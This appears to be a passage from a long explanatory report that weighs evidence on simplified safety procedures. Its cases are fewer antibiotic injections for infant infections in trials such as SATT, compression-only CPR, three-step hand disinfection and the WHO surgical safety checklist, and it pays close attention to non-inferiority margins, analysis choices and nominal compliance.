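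Both simpler treatments passed in the primary analysis. In the intention-to-treat analysis, the published upper limit for the four-injection treatment is 5.0, which just fails a criterion of less than 5. The underlying counts give about 4.98, so the failure depends on rounding and the result is best treated as borderline.

The change comes from a few babies whom the per-protocol analysis left out. Treatment had failed in 12 of the 64 left out of the four-injection group (19%) and seven of the 73 left out of the reference group (10%). Numbers this small could easily differ by chance. But babies who miss doses or visits matter a great deal when a treatment is meant to reach families who will not follow the full one. Across all three groups, seven of the 202 babies left out died within a week (3.5%), compared with 28 of the 2,251 included (1.2%).

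### What SATT did not test

All the babies in SATT received treatment outside hospital, so the trial does not show how any of the three regimens compares with the hospital care that WHO recommended. Four injections might work as well as 14 at a clinic but less well than a week on a ward with nurses and oxygen.

SATT also measured efficacy more than effectiveness, because staff gave nearly every dose. Mir and colleagues warn that results may be less impressive in ordinary clinics, where adherence might be lower. Improving adherence is a large part of the reason for reducing injections, but the trial did not show that fewer injections improve it. With 14 injections, 91% of babies met the per-protocol standard, compared with 92% with seven or four.

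Some critics thought the babies were not ill enough for a fair test. Families probably refused hospital partly because their baby did not seem very sick. Only 81 of 2,067 blood samples (4%) grew a likely cause of infection. Blood tests can miss infections, but the signs that health workers rely on are imprecise too. WHO (2024) estimates that its seven-sign checklist flags 79% of babies whom physicians judge to have sepsis and 23% of those they judge not to have it. If one baby in ten had sepsis, about 72% of those flagged would be false alarms.

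Including babies without a bacterial infection makes treatments look more alike, because those babies will do equally well on either antibiotic. If a drug is eight percentage points worse for infected babies, but only half the babies in a trial are infected, the difference shrinks to four points and may fall within the margin. Mir and colleagues reply that the earlier Karachi trial used the same entry criteria and still showed that co-trimoxazole was the worse drug. This is reassuring evidence that such a trial can detect a much worse treatment, but weaker evidence that it can detect a slightly worse one.

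### The trials in Africa and Bangladesh

Other teams ran similar trials in Bangladesh and in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya and Nigeria, again with families who had refused hospital. The African trial included an even simpler treatment for severe infection, two injections of gentamicin and a week of oral amoxicillin. According to WHO, this treatment failed in 5.4% of babies, compared with 8.1% of those given the 14 injections.

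A separate trial in the same African countries compared oral amoxicillin alone with injections in 2,333 babies whose only sign of illness was fast breathing. Treatment failed in 19.5% of babies on amoxicillin and 22.0% of those on injections, mostly because the fast breathing persisted. In this trial the simpler treatment did improve adherence, since 98.5% of babies on amoxicillin received every scheduled dose, compared with 90.7% of those on injections.

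Longombe, Ayede and colleagues (2022), in *Oral amoxicillin plus gentamicin regimens may be superior to the procaine-penicillin*, combined the records of 7,617 babies with severe infection from Africa, Bangladesh and Pakistan. They counted deaths, treatment failures and relapses over 15 days. In the intention-to-treat analysis, 11.6% of babies assigned to 14 injections had one of these outcomes, compared with 9.8% of those assigned to seven gentamicin injections plus oral amoxicillin. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points in favour of the simpler treatment.

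This result partly answers the criticism about mild illness, because including babies without an infection would hide a difference between the drugs but could not create one. The evidence is weaker than it would be from a blinded trial, since the families and the staff giving treatment knew what each baby was getting. A plausible explanation for the result is that the form of penicillin the clinics used is thick and hard to inject, and in older babies little of it may remain in the blood by the next day's dose.

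In Bangladesh, the result again depended on the choice of analysis. Amoxicillin was ahead by 1.3 points in the per-protocol analysis, but there was practically no difference in the intention-to-treat analysis. The per-protocol analysis left out 49 babies from the amoxicillin group, 18 of whom did badly, and 35 from the reference group, five of whom did badly. On their own, the per-protocol figures would have made the simpler treatment look safer than it was for families who had trouble following it.

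### Hospital first, then a second offer

WHO's 2015 guideline kept hospital care as the preferred treatment for severe infection. A health worker must first advise the family to go to hospital. If they refuse or cannot get there, the worker offers treatment at the clinic, which consists of a week of oral amoxicillin and seven injections of gentamicin, or two where the health system cannot manage seven. This is a second-tier protocol, a lesser procedure that people receive only after turning down the full one. Whether it is right to offer a lesser treatment to people who refuse the full one is a moral question, but the guideline at least requires health workers to keep offering the full treatment.

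Seventeen of the panel's 18 members supported the two-injection option. They expected it to be easier to deliver, with higher adherence and similar effectiveness. The chair sent them the dissenter's written objections, but none of them changed their minds. The panel rated the evidence for the option, which came from a single trial, as low quality.

The evidence on deaths was also limited. When WHO's reviewers combined the trials, they allowed simpler treatment to be up to 2.5 percentage points worse on treatment failure and half a point worse on deaths. SATT's four-injection treatment met the limit for treatment failure. For deaths, the confidence interval ran from 0.6 points fewer to 0.9 points more, so the reviewers could not rule out almost one extra death per 100 babies. With a death rate of about 1.6%, testing a half-point margin would require roughly 13,000 babies per group, based on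 the sample size formula. The combined trials had about 2,400 per group.

WHO stopped advising hospital care for babies at least a week old whose only sign was fast breathing. These babies get oral amoxicillin at the clinic, with a mandatory check on the fourth day.

### When a second offer can backfire

A second-tier protocol keeps the full procedure for everyone who will accept it. As an invented example, suppose 25 of 100 families accept hospital, and that 95% of babies recover there, 90% recover with the simpler treatment and 70% recover with none. If the clinic offers only hospital, about 76 babies recover. If it also offers the simpler treatment, and every family that refuses hospital accepts it, about 91 recover. Even if every family chose the simpler treatment over hospital, 90 would recover, so the clinic would still be right to offer it.

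The danger is greater when most people already accept the full procedure and the simpler one is much worse. Ariff, Soofi and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation research to increase treatment coverage of possible serious bacterial infections*, found that in rural Sindh, the province around Karachi, 92 of 98 families with a critically ill baby accepted hospital care, compared with only 55 of 495 families whose baby had a severe infection. The parents' decisions evidently depended on how ill the baby was.

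Now suppose that 94 of 100 critically ill babies go to hospital, where 80% recover, compared with 50% on the simpler treatment and 20% with none. Offering the simpler treatment to the other six would save about two more babies. If six of the 94 families then decided against hospital because an easier option was available, the entire gain would disappear. In general, the offer helps as long as:

families who would otherwise get nothing × (benefit of simpler treatment over none) > families who switch × (benefit of full treatment over simpler)

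The trials cannot show how many families would switch from hospital to simpler treatment, because every family in them had already refused hospital. In SATT, only 2% of eligible families accepted admission, well below the quarter or more that the earlier figures for Karachi imply. The prospect of treatment nearby may have led some of them to refuse. But SATT had excluded critically ill babies and found many others early through home visits, so its families had less reason to accept hospital.

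### The second offer in ordinary clinics

Ariff and colleagues tested the WHO guideline in ten government clinics, with trained staff and outside monitors. Of the 937 families whom staff advised to go to hospital, 781 (83%) refused and accepted clinic treatment instead. Among their babies, 92% were cured and six died (0.8%). Of the 156 babies who went to hospital, twelve died (7.7%), but most of the critically ill babies were in this group, so the higher death rate is weak evidence about the quality of the hospital.

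Adherence was lower than in SATT, even though the clinics used the two-injection option. Of the 440 babies the clinics treated for severe infection, 69% received every dose, and 16% missed so many doses that the researchers counted them as non-adherent.

Families in Tigray, Ethiopia, were more willing to go to hospital. Leul, Hailu and colleagues (2021) report in *Innovative approach for potential scale-up to jump-start simplified management* that all 27 families with a critically ill baby agreed to go, as did 117 of the 181 whose baby had a severe infection. Local health workers treated the other 64 babies. All 64 got both injections, 63 finished the amoxicillin, and none died. This is encouraging, although zero deaths among 64 babies is compatible with a true death rate of up to about 5%.

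The results were more worrying in Mbeya, Tanzania, where *Management of possible serious bacterial infections in young infants* (Ngadaya, Manu and colleagues, 2024) examined a pilot programme in three districts. Only 174 (28%) of 621 families with a severely ill baby accepted hospital care. Clinics treated the other 447 babies with gentamicin and amoxicillin and asked the families to return on the fourth day, but only 184 (41%) did. According to the records, 66.4% of the 447 babies recovered and 7.8% died, but the outcome for roughly a quarter was not recorded.

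The death rate may therefore have been well above 7.8%, which is already several times the rate in SATT, though some of these babies may have been sicker than those in SATT. Ngadaya and colleagues think many more would have died without the clinic treatment, which is likely, but there was no comparison group. Even with fewer injections, the treatment requires clinics to have the drugs and someone to check on the baby. When the researchers visited after the end of intensive support from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, only 64.5% of facilities had both drugs in stock.

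### The 2024 recommendations

WHO (2024) became more cautious about the simplest treatment. Its panel strongly recommends at least seven days of gentamicin injections with oral amoxicillin, and says clinics may consider two days of gentamicin if seven are not feasible. In 2015 both options had a strong recommendation. Guideline Central's summary, *Management of Serious Bacterial Infections in Infants Aged 0–59 Days* (2024), states that health workers should still refer babies with severe or critical illness to hospital first. Critically ill babies who cannot go should get at least ten days of injections with both ampicillin and gentamicin, so the alternative to hospital is hardly simpler for them.

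The panel also lowered its rating of the evidence for the seven-injection treatment from moderate to low, because too many babies had dropped out of the trials relative to the number of bad outcomes and some parents had not given the amoxicillin properly. It still made a strong recommendation, based partly on its members' clinical experience, because it wanted health workers to have clear guidance when a baby could not go to hospital.

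The panel left SATT's four-injection treatment off the list because it had no benefit over the 14 injections. That is a strange objection to a treatment designed to give the same results with ten fewer injections. But the borderline intention-to-treat result and the uncertainty about deaths are better reasons to prefer the alternatives. The recommended treatment has also become less simple since the 2015 guideline. After the first week of life, parents now have to give amoxicillin every eight hours instead of twice a day.

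### Clinic treatment against hospital treatment

The earlier trials had not compared simpler treatment with hospital care. *Inpatient versus outpatient management of young infants with a single low-mortality-risk sign* (Baqui, Shahidullah and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Tanzania. The trial enrolled 7,001 babies at hospitals between 2021 and 2024. Each baby had exactly one of three signs that carried a low risk of death in the African data: a high temperature, severe difficulty breathing in which the chest sinks inwards, or fast breathing in the first week of life. The researchers excluded babies with any other sign of severe infection, severe malnutrition or another serious illness.

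Half the babies were assigned to hospital for at least seven days of ampicillin and gentamicin injections. The other half went home with a week's supply of amoxicillin and had two gentamicin injections, one at enrolment and one the next day. Teams that had not taken part in enrolment or treatment visited the babies to record how they were doing. A poor outcome meant death, critical illness, another serious infection, a new sign of severe infection, or an original sign that persisted to day 8.

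The margin was 1.8 percentage points, on an expected rate of 6%. This was much stricter than SATT's margin of five points on an expected 10%. It had to be stricter because these families had not refused hospital, so the alternative was full treatment. By the formula above, the trial needed about 3,650 babies per group, close to the 3,500 it had.

Poor outcomes occurred in 7.7% of babies assigned to outpatient treatment and 7.8% of those assigned to hospital. The upper limit of the interval was about 1.2 points in the intention-to-treat analysis and about 1.1 in the per-protocol analysis. Both are below 1.8, so the conclusion does not depend on which babies the researchers counted.

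Nine babies died in the outpatient group and 23 in the hospital group, but the original signs of illness persisted to day 8 slightly more often in the outpatient group, by 0.8 percentage points. These differences nearly cancelled out in the combined figure because it counts both a death and a lingering fever as one poor outcome each, although few parents would consider them equally bad.

Baqui and colleagues suggest that babies in hospital may have caught infections there, but the trial did not establish what caused the extra deaths. With 32 deaths in total, the size of the difference is uncertain. Adherence was high in both groups, with 90.8% of outpatients and 87.7% of babies assigned to hospital receiving every dose. The researchers had also trained hospital staff and strengthened ward care, so poor preparation does not obviously explain the hospitals' results.

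They recommend that WHO make outpatient treatment the first choice for babies with one of these low-risk signs, even when the family is willing and able to go to hospital.

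## What happened when resuscitation and hand disinfection were shortened?

In SATT, staff gave nearly every dose, so fewer injections could do little to improve adherence. But nobody supervises a passer-by who sees someone collapse, and few people watch how nurses disinfect their hands. Researchers have tested shorter versions of both resuscitation and hand disinfection, partly in the hope that more people would carry them out.

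Supporters of the shortened procedures claim that they work as well as the full ones when people carry them out, and that more people do so. A study can support one claim without testing the other.

### Why rescue breaths became optional

When someone's heart stops, a bystander can keep some blood moving by pushing hard and fast on the middle of the chest until an ambulance arrives. In standard cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the bystander pauses after every 30 compressions to blow two breaths into the patient's mouth. The short version, which the American Heart Association promotes as hands-only CPR, leaves out the breaths. The association endorsed it in 2008 to encourage more people to act, according to HealthDay's *Confused About CPR?* (2026).

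Even when people give breaths well, they interrupt chest compressions to do it. Compressions gradually build up the pressure that drives blood into the heart muscle, and the pressure drops to almost zero when compressions stop. Bray, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science*, give this as one reason to put compressions first. They wrote the adult guidance of the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR), which reviews the evidence on CPR for guideline writers around the world.

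Breaths are also difficult because the rescuer has to open the airway and get enough air in, which untrained people in simulations usually fail to do. Many people are reluctant to put their mouth on a stranger's, and Bray and colleagues worry that a routine that begins with breaths may lead to no CPR at all.

Hands-only CPR has its own drawbacks. It can work because the lungs still contain oxygen when the heart stops, as the emergency physician Clifton Callaway explains in Reuters' *More people might survive cardiac arrest if more bystanders tried hands-only CPR*, but that oxygen lasts only a limited time. A rescuer who never pauses may also tire and push less deeply.

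### Trials by telephone

Emergency dispatchers talk many callers through CPR, so researchers can randomly assign callers to hear compression-only or standard instructions. NEJM Clinician describes a 2010 analysis that combined the three trials that did this, with 3,031 adults in total. Of the patients whose callers heard compression-only instructions, 14% survived, compared with 12% of those whose callers heard standard instructions. None of the trials had shown a clear difference by itself. If the two-point difference is real, one more patient survives for every 50 whose callers hear the shorter instructions.

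However, standard CPR in these trials called for two breaths after every 15 compressions, so it interrupted compressions twice as often as standard CPR does now. Leaving out the breaths may therefore help less today.

*Compression-only or standard cardiopulmonary resuscitation for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2025) combined four trials and found that patients were 1.22 times as likely to leave hospital alive after compression-only CPR as after standard CPR. The 95% interval was 1.01 to 1.46, so the benefit may be close to zero. For survival with good brain function, the ratio was 1.10, with an interval of 0.80 to 1.51, which is compatible with either a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

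The newer figure seems to come from the same patients as the 2010 result, so it probably isn't a second confirmation. Bray and colleagues list only three randomised trials that measured survival to discharge or 30 days, and all three date from 2010 or earlier. The fourth trial measured survival to one day.

Bray and colleagues did not combine the studies because of a very serious risk of bias and large differences between them. The 2025 analysis found almost no inconsistency between the trials' results, but trials with consistent results can still share a flaw. HCN's *Bystander sCPR and Chest Compression-Only CPR Yield Similar Outcomes in OHCA* summarises a broader analysis of five trials and 13 observational studies, which found no significant difference in survival to discharge.

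The telephone trials compare outcomes after each set of instructions, even when callers gave the breaths badly or skipped them. They therefore measure effectiveness, but only among people willing to help. *Push hard, push fast, if you're downtown* reports that dispatchers in the Seattle trial gave the randomly assigned instructions to willing bystanders. Such a trial can't show whether the short version persuades people to help who otherwise wouldn't.

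Ambulances in that trial took an average of four minutes to arrive, which favours a method that relies on the oxygen already in the body. A Swedish observational study is somewhat reassuring because it found no difference between the two versions, whether the ambulance took less or more than eight minutes.

### Bystanders who know how to give breaths

Patients may lose more when a bystander who has taken a CPR course skips breaths, because trained people are more likely to give them properly. The Swedish TANGO2 trial tests this. Its pilot, reported in *Compression-Only or Standard Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation for Trained Laypersons in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Riva, Boberg and colleagues, 2024), randomised 2,168 emergency calls in which someone had seen or heard the collapse and a trained bystander was present. In 1,250 of these calls, the patient really had a cardiac arrest and an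 ambulance crew treated it.

One day later, 28.6% of patients in the compression-only group were alive, compared with 28.4% in the standard group. With about 600 patients in each group, the true difference in survival could be around five percentage points in either direction.

Bystanders also didn't always do what the dispatcher told them. In the compression-only group, 16.3% switched to standard CPR, and 18.5% of the standard CPR group switched to compressions only. This switching makes it easier for the shorter version to pass a non-inferiority test, and Riva and colleagues want to reduce it in the main trial.

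The main trial has not answered the question yet. TrialX's *Compression Only CPR Versus Standard CPR in Out-Of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a registry entry dated 13 May 2026, lists it as recruiting, with sites in Sweden and northern Italy. The trial will measure survival to 30 days. It excludes children and patients who have obviously suffocated, so even a clear result would not change the advice for them.

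### Breaths done well and badly

How compression-only CPR compares with standard CPR may depend on how well people give the breaths. Bray and colleagues describe a study from the 1980s in which 31% of patients survived when bystanders performed standard CPR correctly, 20% when they gave compressions alone, and 8% when they performed standard CPR incorrectly.

On these figures, standard CPR saves more people than the short version only if at least 52% of bystanders do it correctly. Health professionals did so in 58% of cases and lay bystanders in 42%, so the full procedure would save slightly more people than the short version when professionals perform it and slightly fewer when lay bystanders do.

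These figures are unreliable because they are unadjusted and because the researchers judged the quality of CPR partly by its effect. A patient who was already doing better could make the same CPR look more competent. ILCOR also cites a 2021 analysis by Schmicker and colleagues, which found that rescuers struggle to keep to 30 compressions and two breaths, but that patients survive more often when rescuers manage it. The difference in survival may arise partly because these rescuers are also better at the rest of resuscitation.

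### Do more people act?

Surveys show that the public prefers hands-only CPR for strangers, but people may act differently when someone collapses. Swedish records are better evidence because they show what bystanders did. According to Reuters, researchers examined 30,445 cardiac arrests witnessed by bystanders between 2000 and 2017. The share of patients who received any CPR from a bystander rose from 40.8% in the first years to 68.2% in the last.

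Compression-only CPR accounted for about nine-tenths of this increase, rising from 5.4% of patients to 30.1%. Standard CPR also rose slightly, from 35.4% to 38.1%. One would expect this pattern if the short version had brought in new helpers rather than led existing ones to do less.

This doesn't prove that dropping breaths caused the increase. Jerkeman, Lundgren and colleagues (2022), in *Association between type of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation and survival*, note that about half of all Swedes now have CPR training. In the 2015–2019 records they analysed, dispatchers had coached 66% of the bystanders who gave only compressions. That coaching may have contributed more to the increase than dropping breaths did. Bray and colleagues cite other studies in which CPR became more common after dispatchers switched to compression-focused instructions, but before-and-after comparisons have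 the same weakness.

The benefit of the extra helpers depends on how well the short version works. In the older Swedish data, patients were 2.6 times as likely to survive with standard CPR as with none, and twice as likely with compressions alone. If 40% of patients would otherwise get standard CPR, replacing it completely with compressions alone would require 64% to get help for as many patients to survive. Offering both versions avoids the risk of lower survival, as long as the people who can give breaths continue to do so.

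The gap between 2.6 and 2 may also have little to do with breaths. Among the 13,481 patients in the 2015–2019 data, 15% survived after standard CPR and 11% after compressions alone. But professionals made up 23% of the bystanders who gave standard CPR and only 10% of those who gave compressions alone. Bystanders who gave standard CPR were also more than twice as likely to connect a defibrillator. After adjusting for such differences, Jerkeman and colleagues found no convincing difference in survival. A few of their analyses favoured standard CPR, such as the one of patients aged 73 or over, but they made so many comparisons that this could easily be chance.

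The HeartRunner trial, presented at the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) congress in 2026, tested alerting community volunteers to nearby cardiac arrests. ESC (2026) reports that more patients received CPR and defibrillation from bystanders, but 30-day survival was not significantly better. Testing a shorter procedure therefore requires measuring outcomes as well as how many people act.

Simplifying CPR has also not convinced everyone that they can do it. Nearly six in ten Americans still believe that only people with special training should perform hands-only CPR, according to Scripps News' *Why knowing CPR matters more than you think*.

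### The current advice, and who still needs breaths

Bray and colleagues strongly recommend that dispatchers give callers compression-only instructions for adults, although the evidence for this is of low certainty. They also say that every adult in cardiac arrest should get compressions, and that bystanders who are trained, able and willing should add breaths. ILCOR also wants courses to teach both versions, partly because instructors might stop teaching breaths if the guidance favoured compressions too strongly.

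Breaths matter more when lack of oxygen has caused the heart to stop, as in drowning or suffocation, because chest compressions then mostly circulate blood with little oxygen in it. ILCOR also recommends breaths where ambulances take a long time to arrive. The case for leaving out breaths applies only to adults, because children more often go into cardiac arrest from a breathing problem and ILCOR found no studies of unassisted bystanders that looked at children alone.

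These exceptions rest more on physiology than on patient data. Two studies of adults whose hearts had stopped because of breathing problems found no difference in good neurological outcomes between CPR with and without breaths. The exceptions are still sensible despite the weak evidence, because wrongly skipping breaths for a drowned child could do far more harm than wrongly giving them to an adult with heart disease.

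### Six steps that few people complete

Hospital staff disinfect their hands with alcohol rub many times a day. WHO recommends a six-step technique for this. Staff rub their palms together, then each palm over the back of the other hand, then the palms again with the fingers interlaced. They then rub the backs of their fingers against the opposite palm, each thumb inside the other hand, and finally the fingertips of each hand in the opposite palm.

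For *Compliance with the World Health Organization hand hygiene technique* (Tschudin-Sutter, Sepulcri and colleagues, 2015), observers spent 520 hours watching staff at the University Hospital Basel. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* (Tartari, Bellissimo-Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff cleaned their hands on 93.2% of the occasions when they should have, but that adherence to the six-step technique was only 8.5%. A hospital that recorded only whether staff used the rub would report excellent adherence. Unlike a reflexive click on "approve", which catches no errors, a hasty rub still kills bacteria, so it isn't quite nominal compliance.

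People tend to skip the same steps. In earlier observations in Basel by Widmer (2011), nurses missed the steps for thumbs and fingertips 83–90% of the time and doctors 95–97%, although the hospital had routinely trained staff in the technique since 2007.

Other evidence on training is mixed. In *Hand Hygiene Accuracy of Students and Staff at a Dutch Dental School*, only 2.8% of 250 participants covered their hands completely, and students near the end of their training did no better than beginners. But in *Hand Hygiene Education Components Among First-Year Nursing Students*, the share of students who did every handwashing step correctly rose by about 22 percentage points after a short instructional video, compared with 1.5 points in the control group. It may still be possible to get more people to do the full technique, at least for a while.

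### Three steps in Basel

The Basel team tried a shorter technique instead. Staff spread the rub over all surfaces of their hands, then rubbed their fingertips and thumbs. This dropped several movements but kept the steps for the two areas people tend to miss.

Tschudin-Sutter (2017), in *Simplifying the WHO 'how to hand rub' technique*, first compared the three-step and six-step techniques under experimental conditions. According to the abstract reposted by IVTeam, the typical reduction in bacteria was 4.45 with three steps and 3.91 with six, on a logarithmic scale where each extra point means ten times fewer bacteria left. The short technique therefore left about one bacterium in 28,000 and the full one about one in 8,000.

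The team then randomly assigned 12 hospital wards to one of the two techniques. *Simplifying the World Health Organization Protocol* (2019) reports that staff on the three-step wards followed their technique correctly 51.7% of the times they used the rub, compared with 12.7% on the six-step wards. They also cleaned their hands on 75.9% of the occasions when they should have, compared with 65.0% on the six-step wards. With so few wards, some of that second difference may be due to which wards were assigned to which technique.

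The reduction in bacteria was nearly the same, at 0.97 points with three steps and 1.04 with six. The researchers concluded that hospitals could safely replace the six steps with three. Three steps are probably a safe replacement for the six-step technique as the Basel staff performed it, which was usually incomplete. The ward result does not show that three steps reduce bacteria as much as six complete ones.

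### Six steps in another hospital

Price, Reilly and colleagues (2015), in *Hand hygiene techniques*, reached the opposite conclusion. They assigned 120 doctors and nurses at a large teaching hospital to disinfect their hands in three or six steps, gave them an instruction card and had two researchers watch. Everyone assigned three steps completed them, but only 65% of those assigned six completed them all. Even so, six steps removed more bacteria. The typical count fell from 1,900 to 380 per millilitre of sample with six steps and from 1,200 to 750 with three.

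| Trial | Followed the technique: three steps / six steps | Bacteria removed: three steps / six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tschudin-Sutter, laboratory | – | 99.996% / 99.988% |
| *Simplifying the World Health Organization Protocol*, wards | 51.7% / 12.7% | 89% / 91% |
| Price and colleagues, teaching hospital | 100% / 65% | 38% / 80% |

Adherence explains part of the conflict. Far more people completed all six steps under observation than on the Basel wards. Those who completed them removed more bacteria than those who followed only part of the technique, and took no longer. But adherence can't explain why three steps did better in the Basel laboratory.

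The two teams also tested different three-step techniques. Price and colleagues used one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which people put the rub in one palm, rub their hands together and cover all surfaces. The Basel team had adapted it to focus on the fingertips and thumbs. If those areas carry many of the remaining bacteria, the Basel version could work much better despite having the same number of steps.

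Chance may also explain some of the difference. The six-step group in Price and colleagues' trial started with more bacteria on their hands, and the uncertainty ranges for the final counts overlap.

Which technique a hospital should prefer depends on which estimate of bacterial removal it uses. As a rough calculation, suppose staff clean their hands as often as they did on the Basel wards and that a skipped cleaning removes nothing. With the bacterial results from those wards, the three-step technique removes 68% of bacteria across all occasions and the six-step technique 59%. With the results from Price and colleagues, the figures are 28% and 52%. With those results, the three-step technique would remove fewer bacteria even if staff never skipped a cleaning, because it removes only 38% each time.

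### Fewer bacteria, fewer infections?

None of these three trials counted infections, the outcome patients care about. Bacteria on hands are a surrogate outcome, a measure used in place of the harm of interest because it is quicker or cheaper to collect. *Factors associated with hand washing effectiveness* cites an estimate that 5.7% of patients in Europe have an infection they caught in health care. By the formula used for the infant trials, a trial would need about 11,000 patients per group to rule out an increase of one percentage point. It would need more than that in practice because patients on the same ward share staff. With bacterial counts, 120 doctors and nurses were enough to find a difference.

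The surrogate is reasonable because hands carry bacteria between patients. *Factors associated with hand washing effectiveness* also cites a hospital-wide hand hygiene campaign that reduced infections by 40%. But a campaign can change how often staff clean their hands as well as how they do it, so a hospital cannot infer from its success how many steps are necessary.

A lower count might make no difference to patients if both techniques already leave too few bacteria to infect anyone. Tartari and colleagues report a laboratory study in which about ten *E. coli* bacteria were enough to pass from one person's skin to another's. Hands in clinical care rarely carry more than about 1,000 bacteria, so the hypothesis is that a hundredfold reduction would prevent transmission. Both techniques achieved only about a tenfold reduction on the Basel wards, so neither may have been adequate. However, the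 number of bacteria needed for transmission differs between species, and nobody has determined it precisely.

The amount of hand rub may matter as much as the movements. Most manufacturers recommend 3 ml, but Tartari and colleagues are concerned that staff use less than 1 ml on average. Laboratory tests with a full dose may therefore overstate how well either technique works on a ward.

A larger trial may not settle whether infections differ either. MedPath's *SIMPLIFY the Hand Hygiene Procedure* describes a planned international trial, listed as not yet recruiting, that would compare three steps with six. Its main outcome is how often staff clean their hands when they should. The trial would test the claim about adherence more thoroughly, but adherence is also a surrogate for infection.

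### Which steps cover the skin?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *A System for Computational Assessment of Hand Hygiene Techniques*, looked for hand-rubbing steps that add little to the others. They asked 29 students and university staff to rub their hands with fluorescent gel, and photographed the hands under ultraviolet light after the whole technique and after individual steps. A computer then estimated how much skin the gel would miss if people left out a step.

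Leaving out the step for the back of one hand would miss about 40% of that surface. But leaving out both the interlaced palms and the fingertips would reduce coverage by at most 1% on any side of either hand. These steps take three movements, because each hand's fingertips need their own. Wang and colleagues estimate that each movement takes about three seconds, so skipping all three would save nine seconds per cleaning. Tartari and colleagues mention a group of nurses who disinfected their hands 112 times per shift. These nurses would save about 17 minutes per shift.

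The suggestion to drop the fingertip step conflicts with the Basel technique, which deliberately keeps it. Wang and colleagues measured how much skin was wet, not how many bacteria survived, and their overhead camera did not show the sides of the fingers clearly. They cite earlier studies in which coverage correlated strongly with bacterial reduction, but a correlation across the whole hand does not show that a small dry patch is harmless. Fingertips constantly touch patients and equipment, and laboratories following a European standard take their bacterial samples from them.

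Their images also show that a better routine might need a new step. Even after all six steps, the gel covered only 88% of the backs of people's hands on average. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a step, rubbing each wrist inside the opposite hand, which could take up some of the time saved elsewhere in the routine.

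## When has removing a check done harm, and when has keeping one added little?

Organisations rarely run a trial before they add or drop a safety check. Hospitals adopted surgical checklists faster than evidence for them accumulated, and children's hospitals have had two nurses check medicines for decades without knowing whether the second nurse prevents errors. In 2017, Uber removed the second person from its automated test cars in Arizona, and about five months later one of the cars killed a pedestrian.

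### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

WHO's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Some items concern the patient, such as the site of the operation. Others require the staff to talk to each other. For instance, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon says how much blood the patient may lose.

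Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight cities, including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 patients afterward. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications, including deaths, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

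The researchers also tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the incision and counting the sponges afterwards. Teams took all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% after. But one hospital already took all six for 94% of patients and stayed at that level, and its complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how often they took place. Something unrelated to the checklist may also have changed between the two periods.

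The likely reason is much clearer at another hospital, where the share of patients who got antibiotics correctly rose from 29.8% to 96.2% and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. This hospital contributed a good deal to the overall result. In the other seven, complications fell from about 10% to 7%.

Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year so that slow trends in surgery would have little influence. The fall in complications also remained after they adjusted for whether a data collector was in the room. Still, staff knew their hospital was taking part. Each site also had a local project leader and a full-time data collector, and most hospitals that adopt the checklist have neither.

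### The checklist in Ontario

Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reports that the United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had national checklist programmes when the study appeared.

Hospitals in Ontario, Canada, also adopted checklists. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 109,341 patients before the change with 106,360 after it, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that deaths fell by only 8.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

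With so many patients, the researchers were very unlikely to have missed a fall of nearly half, but a smaller benefit remains possible. If the 95% interval around 8.5% includes zero, it must also include a reduction in deaths of about 17% or more. A reduction that large would easily justify a routine that Haynes and colleagues found cheap and quick to introduce.

One explanation for the gap between the studies is nominal compliance. A team ordered to use a checklist can tick every item without having the conversation the items are meant to start.

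Another possible explanation is that the Ontario researchers looked too soon, before teams had learned to use the checklist well. A five-year Australian study found 23.3% fewer deaths. However, surgery may improve over five years for many other reasons, and the benefit in the eight-hospital study appeared within months.

The first result may also have overstated the checklist's benefit, at least for rich countries. Ontario's hospitals are most like the four high-income hospitals in the original study, where deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%. The published percentages imply about 18 deaths before the checklist and 11 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All four hospitals already had policies on monitoring patients' oxygen and giving antibiotics in the operating theatre, so there was less for the checklist to improve. Only one of the four poorer hospitals had the antibiotics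 policy.

This last explanation probably accounts for much of the gap in deaths. It works less well for complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the high-income hospitals, a drop too large to dismiss as chance. Nominal compliance could explain why other hospitals did not repeat that improvement, but someone would have to watch the teams at work to find out.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies. In a British one, complications after orthopaedic surgery fell from 8.5% to 7.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. In an American study, deaths barely changed, but wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. Bowel surgery was the only one of the seven kinds studied that had a clear drop in infections. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers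 13 studies, none of them randomised.

### Do patients do better when teams use the checklist?

If nominal compliance is the problem, patients should do better where teams actually use the checklist, and some studies find that they do. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links use of an adapted checklist to 62% fewer deaths.

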